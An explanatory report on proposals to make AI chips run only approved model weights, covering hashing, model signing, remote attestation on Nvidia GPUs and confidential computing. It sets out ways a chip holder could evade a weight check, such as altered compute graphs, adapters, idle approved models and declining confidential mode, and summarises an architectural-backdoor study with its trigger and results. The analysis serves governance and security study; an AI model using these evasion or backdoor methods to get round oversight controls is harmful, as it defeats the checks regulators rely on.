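# Whether Approving Model Weights Limits What an AI Chip Can Compute

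## The proposal that chips run only approved models

Companies train and run modern AI models on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic these models need, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Because the most advanced models need thousands of these chips and only a handful of firms can make them, several researchers have suggested governing AI through the chips. One suggestion is that a chip should run only models that some authority has approved. The most direct way would be for the authority to approve a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and for the chip to block any others.

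Model weights are data, and a programmable chip's code determines what the chip does with data. Requiring approval of the weights might therefore do little to limit what the chip can compute.

### How weights become an output

When someone types a question into a chatbot, a program on the server splits the text into short pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number. The model is stored on disk as a weight file, which is 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. The runtime, the software that manages the job, copies the weights into the accelerator's memory and then launches kernels, small programs that run on the chip. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and another might rescale a list of numbers. The compute graph specifies which operations happen, in what order and on which inputs.

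A matrix kernel multiplies its input by the weights. For example, if the weights are a two-by-two matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) and the input is (1, 4), the kernel computes 2×1 + 1×4 = 6 and 0×1 + 3×4 = 12, then passes (6, 12) to the next kernel. After a long series of such steps, on matrices with millions of entries, the chip has a score for every possible next token. The runtime picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the graph again.

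The kernel would multiply these four numbers in the same way whether they came from a language model or a weather simulation. The output depends on the weights, the input and the software stack, which consists of the firmware, driver, operating system, runtime, kernels and compute graph.

Weights look like the natural thing to approve because they distinguish models that use the same code. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights set by automated training, not from code that engineers write line by line.

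### How a chip could recognise an approved file

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 different values. Changing one bit of the 140-gigabyte file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published two different files that share a SHA-256 hash. The authority digitally signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and it publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the authority signed a given hash, and nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature.

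An allowlist permits only the items on it. To enforce an allowlist of models, the authority would examine each model, compute the hash of its weight file and sign the hash. The chip maker would build the authority's public key into the chip. When the runtime tries to load a weight file, a protected part of the chip would compute the file's hash and allow loading to continue only if the hash has a valid signature. If a distant party also wants proof of what happened, the chip can send a signed report of its hardware and the software it is running, which is called remote attestation.

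A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the authority examined. The authority has to judge beforehand, by other means, whether the model is safe.

### Where the proposal comes from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has produced much of the writing on this idea. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how countries such as the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping to a treaty on AI. Such a treaty might require knowing where every copy of a given model is running. They suggest that if nearly all AI chips were under a governance authority, the authority could restrict them to training or running models that an international body had approved. They discuss this in only a few sentences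 and do not explain how a chip would recognise an approved model.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as "Medium", meaning that the mechanism needs some new technology that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. They expect design and implementation to take two to six years. Mechanisms that need new chips take longer, since those chips must first make up a significant share of the world's computing power. These estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The rating is best read as a quick judgement that no known obstacle rules the idea out.

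They name two difficulties. The first is controlling enough chips, because running a finished model (inference) usually takes far less computing power than training it. If a model needs more than about 64 cutting-edge chips to run, they think controlling the relevant chips may be feasible, though very difficult. If it runs on consumer hardware, they think this probably isn't feasible. The second is chip security, since the restriction works only if the chip can resist an owner who tries to remove it. They conclude that such restrictions could build confidence but are unlikely to give strong guarantees, and they prefer the simpler approach of keeping the weights in a few closely monitored data centres.

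Scher (2026) returns to the idea for a different purpose in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which imagines that governments have banned research that would advance frontier AI. AI models may soon be able to do such research themselves, so restricting human researchers would not be enough, and one remedy is to keep capable models off the chips. Scher compares an allowlist of approved models with a blocklist, which would prohibit named models and admit the rest, and with a simple limit on model size. Evaluators cannot currently rule out that a model has a given ability, which Scher sees as a reason to prefer the allowlist.

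Deciding which models to approve is hard too. An authority might approve models whose developers had filtered the training data, models with the dangerous knowledge trained out of them, models trained to refuse, or models that had failed tests of research skill. Scher finds that all of these methods have serious robustness problems. Chips would also have to attest to the identity of the model they run, which he considers awkward while the hardware and software are proprietary. The closest precedent he can find is digital rights management, the cryptographic locks on films and software, which has a poor record. Those locks, like this restriction, had to work against the machine's owner. The paper lists 28 mechanisms and ranks each group by priority. Restricting chips to approved models ranks last of the five that concern the use of declared chips, although Scher had already excluded the least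 promising ideas.

### What the authority would be approving

An approving body could work much like the certificate authorities for secure websites. A browser checks for a certificate before it treats a site as secure, and a GPU's driver could check for one before it loads a model. However, nobody has a test for model safety as well established as the checks behind a website's certificate.

The authority could instead adopt an integrity rule, approving only the version that the developer released and refusing every altered copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that supports such a rule, in which Qi and colleagues undid a commercial model's safety training by training it further on as few as ten hostile examples, for less than 20 cents. But the rule would also burden everyone who adapts models for harmless purposes. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, a website for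 sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that its users increasingly upload adaptations of existing ones. An integrity rule would exclude most of those adaptations unless somebody examined them one by one. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would leave fewer adaptations to examine, but somebody would have to design another test to identify those models.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes attaching a tamper-resistant second processor, called a guarantee processor, to the accelerator. It could attest that a model had undergone safety training, or that its developers had not trained it on data relevant to biological weapons. A hash of the finished file cannot show this because it contains no record of how the model was made, so the evidence would have to come from the training run itself. IFP presents this as one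 of the more ambitious uses of the technology, after simpler ones such as counting the computation that went into a model. It recommends a three-year programme costing around $30 million, which would first aim to show a prototype working in a relevant environment and would leave industry to build the product.

Approval could also apply to a single job. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that would begin a training run only after all the parties to an agreement had cryptographically approved the workload. This is narrower than approving a standing list of models, and the parties would have to renew their approval for every run.

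### Tying a model to a chip

The allowlist is easily confused with its reverse, in which a model runs only on certain chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) develops several such locks, mainly to protect companies whose models might leak. Its "soft" locks make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. One version involves training the model to work well when a particular share of its weights is zero and badly at another share, which favours chips with circuits that skip zeros.

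Their "hard" locks scramble the weights with a fingerprint of the authorised device, and the device unscrambles them as it runs. One fingerprint comes from the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 8000, which share a processor design, gave the same count, so this method can identify a family of chips but not a single device. The fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values.

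Clifford and colleagues assume an adversary who has the model but not the authorised chip. They exclude anyone with physical access to the authorised hardware, and they state that none of their locks provides security on its own. An allowlist has to stop an adversary who has the chip and wants to run an unapproved model on it, so success with locked models is little evidence that allowlists would work. Locked models and allowlists could be used together, and IFP proposes exporting chips with built-in guarantees alongside models that run only on those chips.

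### Adoption as of December 2026

No government or chip maker appears to have adopted an allowlist of models as of early December 2026. The closest measures deal with where chips go and who uses them. The version of the Chip Security Act that a US House committee passed in March would require exported chips to carry a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

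The Act would let the authorities locate a diverted chip but not switch it off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before connecting. Such a licence determines whether a chip may work, and it need not depend on which model the chip runs. The licences in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), for instance, unlock a set amount of computation of any sort. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips' performance and can report which country the chips are in.

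Two other American measures address related issues. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries including China and Russia. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require government approval before anyone deployed certain advanced models. The requirement would be enforced by law, with fines and prison for violators. The bill was still in committee in November.

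### Whom the rule must bind, and what would count as success

An allowlist has to constrain whoever physically holds the chip, whereas ordinary computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. The holder may own the chip outright and can work on it in private for years. Scher distinguishes three kinds of holder who might break an agreement: states that run secret projects, established AI companies that mostly obey the law, and academics or small groups with few resources. Scher and Thiergart design mainly against states, a standard that present chips do not meet. MIRI's *Summary* of their report notes that current security measures were never meant to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key, the secret on which its signed statements depend.

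Whether an allowlist succeeds against such holders depends on its goal. The most demanding goal is to make unapproved computation impossible. Physically, this requires what Scher and Thiergart call tamper-proof chips, such as a chip in an enclosure that destroys it if anyone breaks in. They rate these "Medium", at one to five years. The check itself would also have to be impossible to bypass in software, which no enclosure can ensure.

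A weaker aim is to make unapproved computation detectable. Verification in arms control usually works this way, and tamper-evident seals and cameras, which Scher and Thiergart rate "High", could be used for this. Detection helps only if somebody is willing to act on it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would rely on detection at first. It would ban clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips in those facilities. Controls on the chips themselves would come later, to allow more uses with fewer inspections.

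Or the rule might only slow unapproved computation. Scher and Thiergart observe that restrictions on data-centre chips could still be effective if consumer hardware can run a model, but much more slowly. Gomes's suggestion to cap the computing power available to workloads without attestation relies on the same reasoning. How much slowdown is enough depends on who holds the chips and what they want to compute. A tenfold slowdown might make a large training run impractical for a university laboratory, but a government that needed only a few thousand answers from a forbidden model could probably tolerate it.

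## What a check on weights does and does not fix

When a chip with an allowlist accepts a weight file, the check shows only that the file contains the same bytes the authority examined. The software determines what the chip then computes and whether it uses those bytes at all.

### What the hash covers

A large model usually comes as a bundle of files, so the authority has to decide which of them to approve. The software industry already has a standard for signing such bundles. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that can cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signer hashes every file and writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). The recipient's software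 hashes the files again to make a second manifest and compares the two. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle site are adopting it.

Model signing relies on recipients who want to know whether a file is genuine. An allowlist could use the same cryptography, but it would have to work without the recipient's cooperation.

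The check is also so strict that it can reject a model identical to the approved one. Many developers store weights in a format called safetensors. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation, each file has a header that gives every matrix's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The header can include free text and end with extra spaces. Adding one space changes the file's hash without changing any weight, so the chip would refuse the file. The authority could avoid this by hashing only the numbers, but it would still have to separately approve each rounded copy that people make to fit a model on a smaller machine.

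Two programs can also load different models from the same file, as the security firm Trail of Bits (2023) found when it audited safetensors. The format's rules now forbid duplicate names in the header and gaps between the numbers, but Hugging Face acknowledges that some programs may not enforce the rule on duplicates.

### Weights are data

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) writes in its *Background* on model weights that weights determine the contents of a model's output. Its *Glossary* uses a definition from a 2023 executive order, in which weights help determine the output. The second wording is more accurate because a model's output is f(weights, input), and the function f comes from the code.

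Two programs can load the same weight file, with the same hash, and compute different outputs. Suppose the file holds the matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input x is (1, 1). One program computes Wx. It gets 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 from the first row and 3×1 + 4×1 = 7 from the second, so its output is (3, 7). The other program computes Wᵀx, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. The rows of Wᵀ are (1, 3) and (2, 4), so its output is (4, 6).

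Even a simple misreading of the file could produce the second result. A safetensors file stores W as the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with a shape of two by two, but doesn't record whether the sequence runs along the rows or down the columns. The documentation specifies rows, so the matrix is read correctly only if the program reading the file follows the documentation.

Also, f does not have to use W. A program can load W, multiply it by zero and then compute a weather forecast from x. If the chip could do a calculation without the weights, some program can load them and then do the same calculation. Checking the hash of W therefore puts no mathematical limit on the output.

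Supporters of approving weights can fairly reply that nobody proposes to approve them for use with arbitrary code. If the code f were fixed, the weights W would determine everything about the model except its input, so approving W would amount to approving the model. But a hash of the weights can't fix the code, so an allowlist of weights restricts computation only to the extent that something else fixes it.

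### The same weights in a different graph

Attackers usually plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, by altering a network's weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) shows that they can put it in a real network's compute graph instead.

Image classifiers often have a pooling step near the end, which shrinks a grid of numbers by averaging neighbours and has no weights of its own. Researchers replaced this step with a version that also received the original image and searched it for a checkerboard three pixels wide. If the checkerboard was there, the new step added large numbers to the grid, which disrupted all the later computation. If not, it added roughly zero.

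On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the altered network classified 80.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 81.4% for a normal network. With the checkerboard in the corner of each image, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, the same as guessing. These figures are for the best of 50 training runs, because a real attacker could also choose which copy to release.

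They then discarded all the weights and retrained the network from scratch on photographs of celebrities. Two other backdoors, which attackers had placed in the weights, disappeared. The backdoor in the graph survived, and the checkerboard now made the network label every face as Will Smith.

The replacement step needs no weights, so the altered network should be able to load a weight file made for the normal one. The file's hash would match, so the network would pass a check on weights. Replacing every weight with an approved one would also leave the backdoor in place.

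This evidence has limits. Bober-Irizar and colleagues studied an attacker who deceives a user, whereas an allowlist has to restrain a holder who knows exactly what the software does. Their backdoor also only made the model worse, which is very different from using the graph to give an approved model new abilities. It couldn't select a particular wrong answer, and it needed a direct path from the input towards the output, which an inspector could look for in the graph.

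Other designs might do more. The same researchers point out that ordinary network components could form NAND gates, simple circuits that can be combined to build any digital logic. A later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), describes work in which an altered architecture leaked or changed the outputs of other users whose requests were in the same batch, and no set of approved weights would rule that out.

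### Additions to the approved weights

A holder could also keep both W and the program Wx and add to them. One common addition is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task. The popular LoRA method (low-rank adaptation) stores the change to each large matrix as the product of two thin ones.

In the small example, the adapter could be u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The runtime computes Wx = (3, 7) as before. It also computes the dot product of v and x, which is 1, and adds 1 times u to the result to get (4, 7). A matrix with rows (1, 3) and (3, 4) would have produced the same output, but that matrix was never in memory, and W has not changed.

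Adapters are small compared with the weights they adjust. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter made of two 4,096 by 16 matrices has 131,072, less than 1% as many. The software library ggml, which runs models on ordinary computers and accelerators, treats an adapter as a separate type of file, so a check that hashed only the main model file would miss it.

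The integrity rule would admit only the developer's own version of a model, but adapters weaken it. Further training that undoes a model's safeguards, as in the experiment Gomes cites, normally changes the weights, so the hash would no longer match. If someone saved the result as an adapter, though, the approved file and its hash would not change. The authority could also require a signature on every adapter, but this would work only if the runtime accurately reported which files are adapters.

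A program can change the result without an extra file by altering the intermediate values that pass from one kernel to the next. For example, adding (1, −1) to (3, 7) gives (4, 6), which is the transposed program's answer for this input. The altered pooling step in the image classifiers was this kind of edit, and it alone destroyed their accuracy. To catch such edits, an authority would have to approve the kernels and the graph as well as the weights.

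### Weights in memory but not in use

A holder can comply with the check by loading an approved model and never sending it a question, which leaves the chip free for other work. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. On an Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, that leaves 66 gigabytes and practically all of the chip's computing time.

Sharing a machine in this way is normal. TensorFlow, Google's software for building and running models, has a server program that combines the graphs of several saved models and runs them in parallel. A data centre might have good reasons to keep a little-used model loaded, so an idle approved model wouldn't by itself look suspicious.

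A check at loading shows that the approved weights were present at that moment, but other data could replace them later. Hashing the chip's memory again every few minutes would show that the weights were still there, but not that anyone was using them. To learn how the chip was being used, an authority would have to account for its spare memory and computing time, which the hash doesn't measure.

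Requiring approved models to be large would close part of this gap, because a model that filled a chip's memory would leave no room for a second one of similar size. But many useful approved models are small. A holder with several chips could also put the approved model on one and run other work on the rest, unless the authority required an approved model on every chip.

### File formats that include operations

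How much the hash fixes also depends on the file format. By design, safetensors files contain no operations. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, saved weights by default in a format called pickle, and opening a pickle file can run any code its maker put inside. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a safetensors file run code when opened.

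The ONNX format (Open Neural Network Exchange), which developers use to move models between software, stores the compute graph together with the weights, so an authority that approved the hash of an ONNX file would be approving a program. ONNX files that compute Wx and Wᵀx would have different hashes even though W is the same in both. An ONNX graph can't contain cycles, but ONNX's *Loop* operation repeats a smaller graph until a condition fails, and its *If* operation chooses between two graphs. Since version 7 of the format, a file can also include the steps for training a model.

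Even this hash does not fully determine what the chip computes. Large weights may be in a separate file, and the main file may record that file's hash but doesn't have to. If a set of weights also appears in the graph's list of inputs, the runtime may let the user supply other values instead. The runtime also provides its own kernels, so the file can specify a matrix multiplication without determining the code that performs it.

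TensorFlow can also save graphs, and its security policy states that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code." The available operations are so powerful that users should assume an untrusted graph can run arbitrary code. For a file that contains only weights, the risk depends on the code that reads it. TensorFlow's developers know of no good way to detect malicious models, so they recommend running untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

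This advice is meant to protect people who download models, but the authority faces the same problem. Anyone who approves a file that contains a computation graph has to judge a program, and nobody has a reliable automatic test for bad programs.

PyTorch's developers also describe models as programs, and they recommend, with good reason, distributing the weights separately from the Python code. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, traces a weakness in the Keras machine-learning library to packaging data with code. But the separation is unhelpful for an allowlist, because a file that contains only numbers is safer to download but gives the authority a hash that fixes less of the computation.

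### How far the check carries

The best argument for checking weights is that they are the expensive part of a model. The code that runs a language model is fairly short and good versions are public, but the weights of a leading model come from a training run on thousands of chips. Someone who has only approved weights can rearrange the graph in many ways, but nearly all of them will produce nonsense, and none will supply the trained weights of a more capable model. Programs that make sensible use of the same weights probably have outputs that differ much less than Wx and Wᵀx do.

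Most people also use software without modifying it. If the standard drivers and runtimes included the check, a company that mistakenly loaded the wrong version of a model, or a tampered copy, would find out at once. Anyone who wanted to run an unapproved model would have to change the software deliberately, and could hardly claim it was an accident. This would matter most for the established, mostly law-abiding companies among the holders that Scher worries about, since their employees might refuse to make the change or might report it.

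The cost argument is weaker against a determined holder, because weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy. Developers have put many models online, so a holder may only need to download an unapproved one. The chip then has to recognise weights that aren't labelled as weights, and it can't do that from the numbers alone. A kernel that multiplies W by x treats both as arrays of numbers, and it gives the same result whether W came from a weight file or arrived as part of the input. An allowlist can't cover inputs, because people write new ones all the time.

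The authority might respond by limiting how much unapproved data can enter the chip. This looks promising for a chatbot, since a typical prompt takes up kilobytes and the weights take up gigabytes. It would work badly for video processing and scientific simulation, which need large inputs. The protected part of the chip would also have to count every data transfer, including those that the runtime doesn't describe as loading a model. Even a perfect limit wouldn't stop the holder from directing an approved model through its prompts.

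Training a new model usually starts from random numbers, which the chip can generate itself, so no weight file is loaded and the check doesn't run. The weights then change at every step, so no list written in advance could contain them. The check might still interfere when engineers reload a saved copy after a fault, which happens often in long runs. But to control who may train a model, an authority would have to approve the training job, because the trained weights don't exist yet.

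## What remote attestation reports about a GPU

Approving weights does not restrict the code that runs on a chip, so an authority that wanted to restrict computation would also need to know what that code was. The obvious way to find out is remote attestation, which Nvidia has offered on data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation (which includes the H100). Remote attestation is part of confidential computing, a group of hardware features that let customers run private work on other people's machines.

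### How a GPU proves its state

Nvidia has published only an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, recorded the data exchanged between the driver and the chip, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

Attestation relies on a unique private key that Nvidia burns into fuses on each GPU at the factory. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one of the chip's security processors can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key. This certificate chains to Nvidia's root certificate, so anyone who trusts the root can check that a key came from a genuine Nvidia GPU.

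When the GPU starts, its security processors load the firmware in stages. In secure boot, they check each stage for Nvidia's signature before running it. In measured boot, the chip also records a hash of what it loads, called a measurement. The measurements can be used to detect an old version of the firmware with a known flaw, which also has a valid Nvidia signature. The GPU then mixes its secret from the fuses with the firmware measurements to make a second key pair, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports.

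A customer's software usually acts as the verifier. It asks the GPU for a report and sends a fresh random number, which the GPU includes in the report so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the firmware and driver versions.

The verifier checks the certificates, asks an Nvidia server whether any have been revoked, and checks the signature on the report. It then downloads the reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions, which Nvidia generates for each release. If a measurement differs from its reference value, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, customers can compare the values themselves or have Nvidia's online service do it. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describes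 the result, which includes the driver version (550.90.07, for example), the firmware version, and a "success" or "fail" for the measurements.

Nvidia therefore supplies the key, the certificates, the list of revoked certificates and the reference values. A company that already trusts Nvidia to make its chips may accept this, but it is harder to accept in a treaty. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay from a MIRI fellowship, points out that anyone who controls a vendor's certifying keys could in principle produce valid reports without the chip. The essay considers it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country.

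### What the GPU leaves to the CPU

Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference-value service lists what GPU attestation covers: the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware at start-up, the GPU's runtime states and configurations, the microcode that the driver loads onto the chip, and a block of signed proprietary data. The list doesn't include the weights or an application's kernels. The reference values are for Nvidia's own products, such as the GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches given as examples on a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body.

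GPU attestation covers only part of the driver. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that a GPU's attestation still passed after they loaded a modified driver component for another project. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly." The driver runs on the main computer, so something on that computer has to measure it.

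Nvidia leaves this job to the CPU. Its confidential mode works only with a CPU that can run confidential virtual machines, through technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, run on the real machine by software called a hypervisor. The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the real machine's main operating system never have.

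The CPU platform also measures the software that starts inside the virtual machine. In a typical measured boot, a protected register holds a value R, and each new component changes it to

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Starting with R₀, the bootloader gives R₁, the operating system gives R₂ and the driver gives R₃. Changing the operating system would change R₂ and therefore R₃, even if the driver stayed the same. No later component can restore the expected value, because that would require finding an input that produces a chosen hash. According to Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a change to the bootloader, the drivers or the software that serves the model changes the measurements.

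The two protected areas then communicate over a connection that the machine's owner can tap, so the driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, derive encryption keys from it and encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU also blocks the rest of the machine from accessing most of its control registers and memory. When Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register locations on an H100 from outside, 7.94% returned non-zero values in normal mode and 0.02% did in confidential mode. Some coordination data remained exposed, which might let a hostile operator interfere with certain operations. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the system can also encrypt the links between GPUs on the newer Blackwell chips.

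A customer needs to check both reports, because the GPU's report alone would show a genuine chip controlled by unknown software, and the CPU's report alone would show approved software connected to an unknown chip. Intel describes an arrangement in which Intel verifies the CPU and Nvidia independently verifies the GPU. Tinfoil, which offers private AI services, puts a small program in the measured image that collects the GPU's report at start-up and adds the outcome to the CPU's signed report.

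### Which layers the reports cover

The table shows what Nvidia's current system measures when a GPU in confidential mode works with a confidential virtual machine. A container packages an application with the files it needs.

| Layer | Does the system measure it? | Who does so | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Yes | The GPU | When the GPU starts |
| Driver | Yes, but the GPU's report gives only its version and the firmware it loads | The CPU platform, as part of the virtual machine's image | When the virtual machine starts |
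| Operating system image | Yes | The CPU platform | When the virtual machine starts |
| Container | Yes, if the customer's policy requires an approved container | Software inside the virtual machine | Before the container receives any secret keys |
| Kernels launched at run time | Only as files, if they are in the measured image or container | The CPU platform or the container software | Before launch; nobody measures kernels that arrive later |
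| Weights | Not by default | The model-serving software, if its makers add a check | When the weights load |
| Inputs | No | Nobody | Never |

The row for kernels matters most for an allowlist, since kernels determine what the chip does with the weights. Customers can move existing applications into confidential mode without modifying them, which suggests that the GPU accepts whatever kernels the virtual machine sends. Gu and colleagues launched their own kernels from a test program. They think Nvidia's software encrypts kernels on the way to the GPU and the chip checks that they arrive intact, but this is partly informed guesswork because the software is closed. Such a check would prevent anyone from altering a kernel in transit, but it would not record which kernel ran.

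An authority could get around this by approving an image whose software launches only the kernels stored inside it. The CPU's measurement would then cover the kernels too, provided the software refused all others. The authority would learn much less from measuring a program that accepts new kernels while it runs.

The measurement can also leave out settings. Two copies of the same program can behave very differently if one starts with a safety feature switched off, so the measurement has to include every setting that affects the result. Gloria Z reports that Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's private AI system and treated incomplete measurement as a major source of weaknesses. The measurement describes the software only at launch, so it stays the same if someone later exploits a flaw and changes the running program.

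### Attestation does not judge the code

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* for containers states the main limit, which is that confidential computing doesn't protect against "a malicious workload image supplied by the model provider". Nvidia's document of the same name for virtual machines also rules out protection against a malicious guest image. In both cases, attestation could work correctly, and the measurement would match its reference value because the supplier of the malicious image also supplied that value.

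Attestation identifies the code, but somebody still has to decide whether the code is acceptable. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who stores private data with an online service. Attestation can show that the service's program is running unaltered, but the user has to read the program to learn whether it keeps the data private or saves a copy of everything.

Nvidia expects that companies will usually rely on signed files and agreed measurements without reading all of each other's source code, but accepts that some high-assurance deployments may need source review or an outside audit. An authority with an allowlist would need that kind of review for everything it approved, including any kernels. Sealed images, which accept no outside code, would at least give the authority something fixed to review.

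### Releasing a model's key to approved code

An attestation report has an effect only if something depends on it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, describes a design in which access to a model's decryption key depends on the report.

The developer encrypts the model's weights and architecture and stores the decryption key with a key-management service. When a trusted program starts in a protected environment on a cloud machine, it creates a temporary key pair and obtains a signed attestation document that contains the temporary public key. If the service finds that the hardware is genuine and the program's measurements match the expected values, it encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and returns it. Only the trusted program has the matching private key, so the machine's owner can copy the encrypted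 model but can't read it. An altered program would have different measurements, and the service would refuse to send it the key.

In *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, Nvidia similarly recommends that the developer release the key only after the workload has proved that it is the approved image, in an approved environment on approved hardware. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model has to load. They also mention encrypting the weights from the start of training, so that even the developer has no direct access to them. The key service must stop accepting a program once someone finds a flaw in it, because the program's measurements would still match.

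Releasing the key only to listed programs is a strong way to protect a secret model, and it controls which code can use the weights. A safety authority could add its own conditions, such as refusing the key to any program without certain filters. But unlike an allowlist for chips, the list doesn't limit which models a chip may run.

Attesting the program does not necessarily identify the model it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program to be generic, so that it contains no secrets and works with many models. Because it receives the architecture and weights as encrypted data, its measurement would be the same for a harmless translation model as for a dangerous one. The key service can identify the key it released, but someone who saw only the attestation could not tell which model was running. The program could hash the weights and include the hash in its report, but the authority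 would have to require a program that did so.

The design also can't stop a holder from running an unencrypted model, whether downloaded or trained in-house. The holder can load the model on an ordinary machine without a key, so the key service never receives a request it could refuse.

### Protecting the tenant or binding the operator

Confidential computing and an allowlist have the same adversary, the party that runs the machine. Nvidia names theft of weights by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers in its developer material. Supporters of using this technology in AI governance can reasonably argue that it is already designed to resist the right sort of adversary, and that companies have commercial reasons to improve it.

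However, confidential computing prevents the operator from spying on or altering a tenant's work, while an allowlist would have to prevent the operator from doing unapproved work of its own. A tenant can refuse to send its data or weights until it sees a satisfactory report, but an authority usually has nothing to withhold that the operator needs. A company or government that runs its own models in its own data centre is both tenant and operator, so it has no reason to require a report.

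The operator can also decline to use confidential mode, a setting that appears as "cc.mode=on" in Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*. Nvidia's trust documents list the GPU's mode among the things the platform operator controls, and they acknowledge that the operator can refuse to run a workload. A tenant who is refused loses the service and can go elsewhere, but if the operator refuses an authority, the operator can run anything on the chip.

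### What would make attestation compulsory

One option is to extend key release to every capable model. If developers kept these models encrypted from the start of training, and the key services followed the authority's rules, nobody could run them outside approved software. This option would not restrict models that are already public or developers outside the system.

Customers could also insist on attestation. In the private AI services that Gloria Z discusses, the user's app checks the server's report before sending any data, and a law could require the same of all commercial services. But an operator that used a model internally, perhaps for the kind of AI research that Scher wants to restrict, would have no outside customers to demand a report.

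A chip maker could instead build the requirement into the GPU, so that it computes only in confidential mode and only for approved software. GPUs already reject firmware without Nvidia's signature, but having the GPU check the software on the main computer would be new. At present, the customer's software decides whether the GPU has passed attestation and switches it to a ready state. Under an allowlist, the GPU would have to verify the CPU's report and an authority's signature itself, because the customer may be the party the rule is meant to bind. Chips already in use might need new firmware, and their owners would have little reason to install it.

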